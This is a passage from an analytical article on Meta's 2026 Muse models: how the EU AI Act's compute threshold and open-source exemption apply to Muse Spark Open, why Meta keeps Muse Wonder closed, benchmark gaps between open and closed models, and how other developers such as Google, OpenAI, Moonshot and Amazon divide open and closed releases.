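or about 40 trillion tokens.

Meta's announcement of the open model doesn't include a training token count or a compute figure. systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* notes that Meta had not published a complete token count for Muse Spark by 10 July either. The token counts of Meta's earlier models don't settle whether Muse Spark Open reached the compute threshold. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens and Scout on about 40 trillion. Muse Spark Open would have needed about 5.5 × 10^24 operations, a little over half the threshold, if it was trained on as much data as Maverick, and almost exactly the threshold if it was trained on as much as Scout.

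The true total is probably higher than this formula's estimate, which covers only the main training run. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, also counts later training and the computing power used to generate synthetic data, according to guidelines it published in July 2025. Muse Spark's reinforcement learning required very large numbers of trial answers, and Meta gave the open version more safety training. If the main run used 30 trillion tokens, it would account for about three quarters of the threshold, and the other work could plausibly have made up the rest.

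Meta surely knows how much computing power it used to train the model. If the model is over the threshold, the Act requires Meta to notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk. If the model is under the threshold but not exempt, Meta must state the computing power in its technical documentation, which regulators can ask to see. The public summary of training content gives data sizes only in broad ranges, so it would probably not show whether the model is over the threshold.

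A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception because it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. Muse Spark Open ranks behind several Chinese open models, which would help Meta make that case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on its capabilities, its size and how many people and businesses use it. Meta's own high-risk rating of the first Muse Spark would count against the company in that decision.

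The threshold also fits the idea of opening the weaker model less well than Constantin suggests, because it measures the computation used in training rather than how a model ranks against others. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, nearly four times the threshold. That model is far weaker than Muse Spark Open, yet it is the one that clearly exceeds the threshold. A company that wanted to stay under it would look for efficient training methods and models with few active parameters. It would not need to hold back a model just because it was the company's best.

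### Free and open under the Commission's guidelines

The license question is easier to answer, and it settles the matter whatever Meta's token count. Under the Commission's guidelines, a free and open-source license must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model without paying. It may require them to credit the developer and distribute the model under the same terms. It may also include narrow safety restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger the public, if these are proportionate and apply to everyone alike.

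The Commission is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative about what counts as open source. The "Built with Muse" label looks like a form of credit, and Meta could defend at least part of its use policy as a safety measure. The Commission also doesn't require the release of training data for the exemption.

The guidelines on the EU's open-source exemption list terms that disqualify a license, including limits based on the number of users and a requirement to get a separate commercial license for particular uses. The Llama license had a user limit. On Riley's reading, the Muse license has the second kind of term, since large hosts need a separate agreement. On Lambert's reading, it has a limit based on the size of the business, which is hard to distinguish from a user limit. Muse Spark Open therefore does not count as free and open on either reading of the $20 million term, and Meta must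 provide the documentation that the exemption would have waived.

The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and do not bind the courts, so Meta could argue that a license under which most people pay nothing meets the wording of the Act. That argument would be difficult to make because the Act's introduction says that models offered for a price or otherwise monetized should not benefit from the exceptions. A license designed to bring in revenue from hosts is a form of monetization.

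The exemption can't explain why Meta opened one model and kept the other closed, because it covers neither. Muse Wonder is closed and could never have qualified, and Muse Spark Open doesn't qualify because of terms Meta chose to add. If Meta had wanted the exemption, it could have used Apache 2.0, which it had used in August. Constantin herself wrote that the exemption is for a "genuinely free and open model", but did not apply that condition to the Muse license.

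Her argument is much stronger for Glimmer. Its weights are public, the Commission accepts its license, and with 29.6 billion parameters it would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold by the same formula. Meta is probably exempt from the two documentation duties for that model. This spares it little work, since it publishes a model card anyway, and it is hard to imagine that Meta chose which models to open in order to avoid those duties.

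European developers may benefit from Muse Spark Open not qualifying for the exemption. A German company that builds the model into a product is entitled to information from Meta about what the model can and can't do, which it could not demand if the model were exempt. The company can also fine-tune the model without taking on Meta's duties. Under the guidelines, it becomes responsible as a developer only if its own training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which almost no customer could afford.

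### Meta, the code of practice and the law in December 2026

Article 53 has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market then, including Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply, but Muse Spark Open came out too late to qualify for the extra time. The Commission's power to fine developers took effect on 2 August 2026, ten weeks before the release. Constantin reports that a fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue, which for Meta would be about $6 billion. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify parts of the Act, mainly by delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but it did not propose to change the exemption for open models.

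In July 2025 the EU also published a code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Europe was on the wrong path with AI, and that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Meta must still comply with the law even though it refused to sign the code. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies. Meta has to show it some other way, and the Commission has said that it may ask such companies for more information. An exemption would therefore be slightly more valuable to Meta than to its rivals, because it would reduce the number of duties Meta has to prove it complies with. Even so, Meta gave up the exemption to keep its commercial terms.

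European law has affected Meta's open releases before. The use policy for Llama 4 withheld the license from people and companies based in the EU because its models could process images as well as text. Meta had said in 2024 that it would keep such models out of Europe because regulation there was unpredictable. Muse Spark Open also accepts images, but Lambert's list of the restrictions in its license does not include an EU exclusion.

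A stronger argument that the Act discourages Meta from opening its strongest models concerns systemic risk rather than the exemption. Muse Wonder is the most likely of Meta's language models to have systemic risk. If it does, and Meta offers it in the EU, Meta must limit the risks for as long as the model is available, and the Commission can order Meta to restrict or recall the model if it fails to do so. Meta could not recall published weights, so a cautious lawyer would advise against releasing them. However, when Wang explained the policy in October, he cited "safety and capabilities" and did not mention European law.

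## Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder stay closed (September and October 2026)

By the time Meta published Muse Spark Open, it had launched three stronger models without releasing their weights. It launched Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, and Constantin reported that day that Meta still planned to open version 1.2 but had not decided about 1.3. Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full followed on 12 October, and three days later Wang gave a general rule that covered both.

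### Muse Spark 1.3

Wang called version 1.3 Meta's biggest jump in performance so far. Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points on the September edition of its index, four more than version 1.2 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta did not change the price per token. A second setting, which let the model reason longer, scored 62, but Meta offered it only to partners in a limited preview.

Most of the improvement came in agent work. On a test of banking tasks, version 1.2 scored 35 percent and version 1.3 scored 47 percent, or 52 percent with longer reasoning, the best result of any model. Version 1.3 improved partly because it took in more text on agent tasks, about 57 percent more than version 1.2. This raised the average cost of an index task from 40 to 55 cents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same overall score, cost 95 cents per task.

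Wang also said that 1.3 was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any current Chinese model. Calling it competitive with Fable 5.1 was generous, since that model scored 66. 1.3 did lead the Chinese models on this index, but only narrowly, because GLM-5.3 scored 60. Anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good as the best model Meta was selling.

### Muse Wonder and its benchmarks

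Meta trained the two Wonder models at Prometheus, a data center that uses about a gigawatt of power. Developers could use Muse Wonder through the API and in Muse Code, but only Muse Code subscribers could use Muse Wonder Full. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) gives Muse Wonder's price as $4 per million input tokens, more than three times that of Muse Spark. Meta also planned to bring Muse Wonder to the Muse agent, starting with paying users.

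Meta's launch post includes results for Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder alongside other companies' frontier models on a broad set of tests, and links to a longer report. It describes tests of legal work, finance, health, memory and long software projects. Constantin mistakenly writes that Meta "published no benchmarks" when it said Muse Wonder had reached the frontier. Kitson (2026) made the same mistake six days later in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

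A company chooses which of its own results to show, so outside tests are better evidence. Chen reported the day after the launch that Muse Wonder Full had scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index. That put it level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and two behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Lambert places the Wonder models behind only Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He uses the same index elsewhere in his article, so his ranking may not be fully independent of the score Chen reports. Still, Muse Wonder Full was clearly a frontier model when it came out, Meta's first since Llama 3.1 unless Muse Spark 1.3 also counts.

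### How far the open model trails

Artificial Analysis changed its index during these weeks, which complicates comparisons between Muse Spark Open and the closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 60 in early September and 45 in mid-October, although its weights had not changed. A model that scored 57 in August may therefore be about as good as one that scored 39 in October.

In mid-October Muse Spark Open scored 39, according to *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The table compares Muse Spark Open with each closed model, using the edition of the index that covers that closed model. Figures marked "about" are estimates.

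| Closed model | Launched | Time before Muse Spark Open | Its score | Muse Spark Open on the same scale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 10 weeks | 57 | about 56 | about 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | 6 weeks | 61 or 62 | about 56 | 5 or 6 |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | 3 days | 44 | about 33 | about 11 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | 3 days | 56 | 39 | 17 |

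The first two estimates subtract Lambert's one point for safety training from version 1.2's score. The third relies on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which tied with Muse Spark Open in mid-October. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gave a version of that DeepSeek model 33 points and Muse Wonder 44. If that version was newer and better than the one that tied, Muse Spark Open would score a little under 33. This estimate fits reasonably well with the score of 36 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)*, which also uses a later edition.

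Only the 17-point gap uses published scores for both models. Comparing those scores assumes that the testers did not change the scale between 13 and 16 October. The gap is larger than the others partly because the newer editions spread models further apart. GLM-5.3 led Muse Spark 1.2 by three points in September and Muse Spark Open by six in October, and the safety training accounts for only about one of the three extra points.

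The index may understate the gap to Muse Wonder Full on unusual tasks. Meta ran that model and Muse Spark 1.3 at several levels of reasoning effort, and averaged each model's scores separately for the kinds of tasks it had focused on in post-training and the kinds it had not. Both models improved on both kinds as they reasoned longer, but when they scored equally on the familiar tasks, Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones. Meta attributes this to Wonder Full's larger and stronger base model. Meta chose the tasks, so an outside test with different ones might find a smaller difference.

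If Meta is right about what causes the two gaps, a skilled team with the open weights might be able to bring Muse Spark Open up to the level of version 1.3 with its own post-training, because the two have the same base model. Post-training would not turn Muse Spark Open into Muse Wonder, because Wonder's advantage comes from its much more expensive main training run.

### Whether Meta has a regular delay

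Muse Spark 1.2 is the only Muse model that Meta has first sold as a closed model and later opened. Meta opened it after 71 days. One case cannot establish a schedule, and Meta probably spent much of that time preparing the model for release.

If Meta opened every model after ten weeks, it would have published the weights of version 1.3 around 12 November. It does not appear to have done so by 5 December, more than 13 weeks after the launch. Artificial Analysis lists the model as proprietary on a page that already recommends Muse Wonder as its replacement. The first Muse Spark and version 1.1 have stayed closed longer, for 34 and 21 weeks, though few people would want them now that a better version is free.

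The dates also suggest that Meta opens a model once it has something much better to sell. It kept version 1.2 closed when it launched 1.3, which was only four or five points better, and opened 1.2 three days after launching Wonder. But the timing could be a coincidence if the safety work happened to finish in October. And if being overtaken by Wonder were enough, Meta could have opened 1.3 as well.

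These dates show that Meta doesn't open every model after a fixed ten-week delay, or automatically open every model it has replaced. It could still be using a longer delay, or opening one model from each generation when the next arrives. A company that wants to build on Meta's open models can rely on the one it has already downloaded, but doesn't know when to expect a better one.

### Wang's rule

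Constantin quotes Wang as saying that Meta "will generally not open-source our most powerful models" and giving "both safety and capabilities" as the reasons. Wang added that Meta intended to keep releasing good open models.

"Generally" leaves room for exceptions, but Wang did not say what would justify one, so any prediction is a guess. Meta might open its best model if it were already behind what others had published, as Muse Spark 1.2 was when it came out in August, or if Chinese open models became so popular that Meta wanted a stronger American one.

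Meta will generally keep its strongest models closed, but it has not promised to open all the others. In November it launched Muse Ember, a cheap model that scored eight points below Muse Wonder. Muse Ember was not among Meta's most powerful models by any ordinary reading, yet Meta offered it only through its own API and Muse Code.

"Our most powerful" ranks Meta's models only against each other. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it is an odd way to measure danger. The harm a model could do depends on its abilities and on what people can already get elsewhere, and neither changes when its developer launches something better. Version 1.2 was Meta's most powerful model on 5 August and its second most powerful version of Muse Spark on 2 September, though the model itself had not changed. Under the same rule, a company far ahead of everyone else could publish the second most dangerous model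 in the world.

"Capabilities" is ambiguous, but the more natural reading is that Meta's best models are too valuable to give away. Zuckerberg had written in August that even a two-month lead was worth a great deal, and giving away the strongest model would end any lead it provided. Wang did not say this explicitly. He could instead have meant that very capable models are dangerous, but he had already listed safety, and "both" implies two reasons. Kitson also treats them as separate, rendering the pair as "security and performance". In May, Wang had mentioned only risks when explaining why Muse Spark was closed, so the second reason was new in October, at least in public.

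### The safety reason

The general case for caution has not changed since the Llama years. People can remove safety training from published weights, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

In 2025, *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, offered some hope of stronger protection. The researchers removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data before training their models. These models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material far better than models with ordinary safety training did. However, they could still use dangerous information if it appeared in their context, which limits the protection for an agent that can search the web or read files. The models also had about 7 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Muse Spark Open.

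One argument against caution is that withholding a model achieves little if people can download an equally good one from somebody else. OpenAI made this kind of comparison in August 2025, before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. It retrained the larger one in biology and hacking to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It concluded that the retrained model was weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model and added at most slightly to what other open-weight models could do.

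The argument supports the release of Muse Spark Open, which at least five Chinese open-weight models outscored in mid-October. Meta's model had 39 points, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 46, GLM-5.3 had 45, Kimi K3 had 44 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash had 41. Step 5 Preview was also ahead. The argument does not support releasing Muse Wonder Full, which had 56 points, ten more than the best of those Chinese models. Publishing it would have given everyone abilities that no downloadable model then had.

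Safety explains Meta's decision to withhold Muse Wonder much better than its decision to withhold Muse Spark 1.3. Meta launched 1.3 on 2 September, and that month it was one or two points better than GLM-5.3. People could already download GLM-5.3 on 18 August, so most of the safety reason for withholding 1.3 was gone before it launched.

All of this uses a general index as a rough stand-in for dangerous abilities. The index covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge, so two models with the same score may differ a good deal in what they know about viruses or how well they break into networks. Meta may have found something in its tests of 1.3 that would justify caution, but it has not given any such finding as a reason.

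The argument from rivals' models also has a weakness. If each developer publishes only what others have already matched, somebody has to go first, and at the moment Chinese companies usually do. Meta will then keep Wonder closed only until one of them publishes something similar. Even a few months can be useful, because defenders can use a closed model to find and repair flaws in important software, and the developer can watch how people try to misuse it before deciding whether to release it. Those benefits justify holding back a new model for a time but not forever, and nothing in Wang's rule prevents Meta from opening Wonder after a stronger model replaces it.

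### The commercial reason

By October 2026, the commercial conditions behind Zuckerberg's 2024 argument for giving models away no longer held. Meta was selling access to its models, and its best model was close to the top of the field.

Opening Muse Wonder would make it harder for Meta to charge a high price for it. Artificial Analysis found that Wonder cost $6.95 per task to run in the November index, about 50 times as much as Muse Ember, and scored eight points higher. Customers who pay that much do so because they can't get the same quality for less. If Meta published the weights, hosting companies could compete for those customers. The Muse license can require large hosts to pay, so Meta could have limited its losses. But on the more likely reading of that license, a big company that ran Wonder for its own use would owe Meta nothing, and those companies are the API's best potential customers.

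The Muse agent gives Meta another reason to keep Wonder's weights private, because any other company could otherwise put the model into a competing agent. Meta is also offering Wonder to the agent's subscribers first, and fewer people would subscribe for a model they could get elsewhere. On Cheeky Pint, Zuckerberg said that Meta trains its models from start to finish to be good personal agents, because its products need a particular mix of skills. He has the agent coach him in mixed martial arts using cameras in his gym, so it has to process the video and advise him in the minute between rounds. Wang uses his to buy obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan. The need for these skills is a good reason for Meta to build its own models, whether or not it releases the weights.

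Meta's spending is a weaker explanation for keeping Wonder closed than it looks, though people often cite it. Zuckerberg had committed $100 billion or more before he saw the new models. Meta had spent or promised that money whatever it did with Wonder's weights, so the total does not in itself favor either choice. The relevant difference is how much each choice would earn from then on. API sales alone are unlikely to repay such sums, since Meta would have to sell 25 quadrillion input tokens at $4 per million to take in $100 billion. Spending matters mainly because Meta has to keep doing it, and investors will accept that more readily if its best model brings in money.

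A free but weaker model can help Meta sell subscriptions to its best one. Muse Spark Open gives developers a reason to learn Meta's tools. Meta's demonstrations on Mac computers ran the model inside Muse Code, and developers who get used to that program can subscribe and switch to Muse Wonder without changing anything else. *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026) also found the open model cheap to run, at 84 cents per index task compared with about $2 for stronger Chinese models. Meta would want its open model to compete well with other open models but poorly with Wonder, as Muse Spark Open does.

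This works only if the open model is far enough behind the closed ones. In early September, an open version of 1.2 would have been about five points behind the best model Meta sold, and many customers would not have paid for that difference. After Wonder launched, the gap was 11 to 17 points. That may be why Meta waited, though neither the company nor Wang has said so.

Muse Ember has since made the open model even less of a threat to Meta's sales. Ember costs 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens, so the example job costs 20 cents. The same job cost $2.10 with Muse Spark 1.1, and the hosts of Muse Spark Open were also charging $2.10 in October. Ember also scored 36 in November, probably about three points more than Muse Spark Open would have. It does much worse on factual knowledge than models of similar overall ability, answering only 21 percent of the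 questions in one test correctly and declining to answer 64 percent. But Meta now sells a better option than the open model for customers who just want an inexpensive coding agent, so the open model is useful mainly to people who need the weights.

Another of Wang's arguments supports opening the strongest models. He said in October that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that these should be American. According to Kitson, he even expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open. If most AI will run on open models, it matters a lot which company makes the best one, and Meta gave up the chance to be that company. Wonder Full would have led the open models by ten points, and even 1.3 would have been roughly level with the best of them. 智东西 asked in its headline whether the strongest American open model would rank only seventh in China. Meta evidently thought protecting its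 best models was more important than having the best open model, which is the clearest sign that by "capabilities" it meant more than safety.

### The "quite dangerous" remark

About five weeks before Wang gave his rule, Zuckerberg told the Sources podcast that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. He didn't name any company. Constantin, who quotes the phrase, thinks Zuckerberg's claim is close to the opposite of what Wang said in October.

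Zuckerberg's remark conflicts with Meta's October policy if by "release" he meant publishing the weights. It doesn't if he meant letting outsiders use a model at all, since anyone with an API account could use Muse Wonder the day it launched. The warning in his August essay about labs that keep powerful models for themselves is just as ambiguous.

He was almost certainly talking about models that outsiders cannot use, which is also the better reading of the essay. Kitson also understood him to mean models that companies keep secret. On that reading, Wang and Zuckerberg don't contradict each other. To accuse Meta of hypocrisy, a critic would need evidence that it used a much stronger model internally for a long time while selling weaker ones. Every developer uses a stronger model internally for a few weeks while testing it before release. Meta must have been doing so when Zuckerberg spoke,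 because Wonder came out only about a month later.

The distinction doesn't remove all of the tension. Zuckerberg objects to secret models because they concentrate power, and a developer that sells access still has a good deal of it. Meta has also made some of its best work harder to get than an ordinary API model. Only partners could use the strongest setting of Muse Spark 1.3 at first, and Muse Wonder Full is available only inside Meta's own coding program. These restrictions are much milder than secrecy but of the same general kind, and someone who took Zuckerberg's warning seriously would want them to be temporary.

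### Siegler's prediction and the months since

In August, Siegler had expected Meta to follow what he saw as the usual American practice with its next large model, then code-named Watermelon, by launching it and then opening it "once it's out there in the wild for a while". But he guessed that if Watermelon matched frontier models, Meta would withhold its weights and distill a weaker model from it to open.

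Meta did not link the code name to Muse Wonder in its launch post, but Wonder fits Siegler's description of a coming model that could compete with the best. If they are the same model, he was right that Meta would keep its weights closed. The first part of his forecast was also correct for Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta opened after ten weeks on sale.

The open model distilled from Wonder had not appeared by early December. Muse Spark Open is a different model, which Meta had finished before it launched Wonder and then trained further for safety. Meta says it will use Wonder to develop specialized models for everyone who uses the Muse agent, but it could offer those models without releasing their weights.

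Muse Ember may be an early example. Meta launched it four weeks after Wonder, and it scored 68.1 percent on a test of business automation, level with the far more expensive Wonder. Distillation from Wonder would explain this result, but so could other causes, such as training both models on similar tasks. If Ember does come from Wonder, Siegler was right about the method but wrong about what Meta would do with the resulting model. Meta does not seem to have opened any other language model since October, so Muse Spark Open remains its best downloadable one.

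## How other developers divide open and closed models

Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and xAI have each published the weights of a language model while selling access to a stronger one, as Meta does now. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and a few Western companies publish the weights of their strongest models, while Anthropic doesn't publish any weights.

### Three ways to open a weaker model

A developer that wants its open model to be weaker than its best can publish a former flagship, train a separate smaller model, or distill one from the flagship. Meta's Muse Spark Open is a former flagship with extra safety training, and its Muse Glimmer is a distilled model.

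Publishing a former flagship gives outsiders the most capable model and costs the least, because the developer has already paid for the training. It also gives away the most to rivals, who can study a model the developer was selling a few weeks earlier. If the newer product has the same base, as Muse Spark 1.3 does, rivals start close behind it. The developer also built the model to run behind its own filters, so it must prepare it for public release.

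A separate smaller model needs its own training run, but the developer can choose a size that fits common hardware, leave out techniques it wants to keep secret, and plan the safety work from the start. Distillation produces a more capable small model for the same money. The two methods overlap, since most developers now use their larger models to help train small ones.

### Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and xAI

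Google has offered open Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini models since February 2024. Google says it builds Gemma from the same research as Gemini, for developers and researchers who want to work with the models directly. Its 2025 technical report on Gemma 3 describes distillation from a larger model, which is similar to how Meta made Glimmer. Gemma 3 and Glimmer are also nearly the same size.

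Google's open Gemma 4 31B scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, five points below Glimmer. Its closed Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 in late October on a harder edition of the index, which lowered GLM-5.3's score from 45 to 32. Gemma would presumably have scored lower on that edition too, putting it well over 20 points behind Gemini. Google has loosened Gemma's license, however. The license for the first three generations let Google restrict use remotely, while Gemma 4 has the standard Apache 2.0 license (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*, lecture at Harvard).

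OpenAI published no open-weight language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and the two gpt-oss models in August 2025. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active. OpenAI trained both as separate models, using methods it had developed for its closed ones, and released them under the Apache 2.0 license. It said it wanted to give people without large budgets a model they could run and adapt, and to have the world build on American technology. Earlier in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was "on the wrong side of history" on open source.

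In OpenAI's own tests, the larger gpt-oss model performed about as well as o4-mini, a closed model from April 2025. OpenAI launched the much stronger GPT-5 two days after releasing gpt-oss. Gpt-oss is the only OpenAI release in Lambert's October 2026 timeline of key open-weight models. If OpenAI's comparison was right, its open model was almost 20 months behind its closed models by December 2026.

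Alibaba, the Chinese internet and cloud company, has opened far more models than either. It publishes most sizes of its Qwen family under Apache 2.0 and offers the largest, the Max versions, only through its own API. In 2025 the biggest open Qwen3 model had 235 billion parameters, while the closed Qwen3-Max had more than a trillion. Alibaba trained the smallest Qwen3 models partly by distilling larger ones. It has a commercial reason for the split, because people who learn to build with a free Qwen model may later rent computers or buy access to Max from Alibaba's cloud.

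xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, comes closest to what Meta did with Muse Spark Open. It published Grok-1 in March 2024 under Apache 2.0. In February 2025 Musk gave a rule: xAI would open the previous version of Grok once the next one was fully out. It published the weights of Grok 2 that August, a year after the model's launch and a month after launching Grok 4. Its license forbids using the model to train other companies' models. Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months, and xAI does not appear to have met that date.

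Musk's rule specifies which model will be opened next and what event will trigger its release, while Wang's specifies neither. But xAI could still decide when a new model was "fully out", and the model it opened in 2025 was two generations old by then. Meta has given developers less information to plan with, but the model it has given them so far is much newer.

### Developers that publish their best

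Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, eight days after Muse Spark Open came out. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot calls it the company's most capable open-weight model and describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. For twelve days, people could use it only through Moonshot's apps and API. The company then put the weights on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Meta had taken 71 days to do the same with Muse Spark 1.2.

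Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came very close to Meta's best closed model, Muse Wonder Full. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the new model had an index score of 55, up from 44 for Kimi K3. Muse Wonder Full had scored 56 on what appears to be the same edition of the index, so its lead over the best Chinese open models had shrunk from ten points to one by the time Moonshot published the weights.

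Moonshot also took a different approach to safety. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 percent for Kimi K3. Removing the material therefore took away only a small part of the improvement over Kimi K3.

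Leaving material out of training should hold up better against retraining than Meta's refusal training, as *Deep Ignorance* found for biology. But Moonshot's own figures show that the same base model can reach 90.5 percent with the right training.

DeepSeek and Zhipu also still publish their leading models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 tied at 32 in late October, the highest score of any open-weight model at the time. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT license. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-changing field, and that publishing earns a company respect and helps it attract talent.

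The French developer Mistral kept some of its flagships closed in 2024 and 2025, then opened Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. Large 4 scored 38 on the index when Mistral announced it in October, 20 points behind the leader. Reflection raised $2 billion in 2025 on a plan to build open American models and earn money from large companies and governments that want to control their AI. Neither company had published the weights of its new model when Lambert wrote on 17 October, but by December Amazon listed both Large 4 and Reflection's Beam as open-weight models.

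### Charging the hosts

Publishing its best model is expensive for a company with no other large business. In a March 2026 essay in *Interconnects*, Lambert argued that very few companies have a real financial reason to build open models. A good release quickly attracts users and attention without a sales force, but the attention doesn't bring in money for the next training run.

Some developers release open models under licenses that charge hosting companies. In his Harvard lecture, Lambert says the $20 million limits for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open apply to companies that sell hosted access, which agrees with Riley's reading of the Muse license. The Chinese developer MiniMax sets its limit at $20 million a year. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, but its license for GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion.

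License terms have tightened for some of the largest open models, while Google has relaxed them for small ones. This makes commercial sense because many people run 30-billion-parameter models themselves, which leaves little hosting revenue for a developer to share in, but hardly anyone can run the 3-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro without a host. Meta follows the same pattern, releasing Glimmer under Apache 2.0 and Muse Spark Open under a custom license. DeepSeek is the main exception to this pattern.

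It is unclear how much money these licenses bring in. Lambert (2026) said in *Podcast #21* that the labs needed to reveal whether revenue sharing was working, because its success would determine whether such releases last. Even if hosts pay little, such terms help protect Moonshot's API, as they do Meta's. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the example job that cost $2.10 with Muse Spark 1.1 costs $4.

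### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight language model built in-house, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Paul (2026), in *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model*, reports that people may use, modify and redistribute it for free, including in commercial products, if they follow a use policy. On Lambert's podcast, co-host Florian Brand described the terms as a revenue-sharing license. Both descriptions could be right if Amazon charges only large hosts, as Moonshot does.

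Amazon (2026) says customers told it that open weights put them in control of their AI. Amazon also has a commercial motive, which Lambert compares to Nvidia's. Both companies sell computing, and cheap, good models increase demand for it. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimized Ergo for its own chips. Zuckerberg could make a similar argument in 2024, when Meta's income came from advertising. Amazon also loses little by opening its own best model, because it can keep selling Anthropic's Claude to customers who want something stronger.

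Ergo is clearly stronger than Muse Spark Open. On AutomationBench-AA, an independently run test of business software tasks, Ergo scored 70.0 and Meta's model scored 49.7. On Briefcase-AA, an independent test of office work, Ergo was rated 1,615 and Meta's model 1,281. Under the standard Elo formula used in chess, a model with that lead would be expected to win about 87 percent of direct comparisons. The gap was even larger on Amazon's own coding test, where Ergo scored 65.4 percent and Meta's model 28.1 percent, but Amazon drew the tasks from its own work.

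The two models scored almost the same on one test, GDPval-AA, with 86.2 for Ergo and 86.3 for Muse Spark Open. Paul reports that Ergo's score is the best among open models, but Amazon's table lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 89.0.

Meta had probably lost the American lead before Ergo. Lambert says the previous leader was Inkling 2 Small, which the start-up Thinking Machines announced on 5 November, three weeks after Muse Spark Open came out.

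### Anthropic

Anthropic sells Claude only through its own products, its API and partners' cloud services, and has never published a Claude model's weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open source a "red herring" in a 2025 interview. He argued that what matters is how good a model is, and that someone still has to pay to run an open one.

Anthropic's safety policy also treats the theft of weights as a danger in itself. It requires stronger security as models become more capable, and Anthropic applied a stricter security level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Publishing the weights would defeat the purpose of this security.

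Much like Anthropic, Meta now keeps its strongest models closed. It has opened one former flagship, however, while Anthropic keeps the weights of its older models private. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists.

### How far open models trail

Several analysts have tried to measure the distance between open and closed models, and their answers depend heavily on the method. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it in days. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For an open model with score x, he finds the first date on which any publicly available closed model had scored at least x:

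lag on day t = t − (first day a closed model reached x)

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. A model's lag grows by one day every day, so by 3 December Kimi's was 93 days. Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the frontier, Kimi K3 was 95 and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 flagship, was 71. The Llama model was closer to the frontier than every later model in this list except Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka gives no figure for Muse Spark Open, but a minimum can be estimated. Closed models had reached Kimi K3's level in April 2026, and Muse Spark Open is weaker than Kimi K3. If the Progress Index ranks the two in the same order, Muse Spark Open was at least about six months behind at release.

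Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. He also counts a model as caught up once its overall score matches, even if it is much worse at some tasks.

The choice of tasks can greatly change how far a model trails the leader. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its main index, which added harder scientific and coding tasks. Private questions or answers now account for 60 percent of the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been three points behind the leader on the previous version, but it scored 46 on version 5, which put it 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

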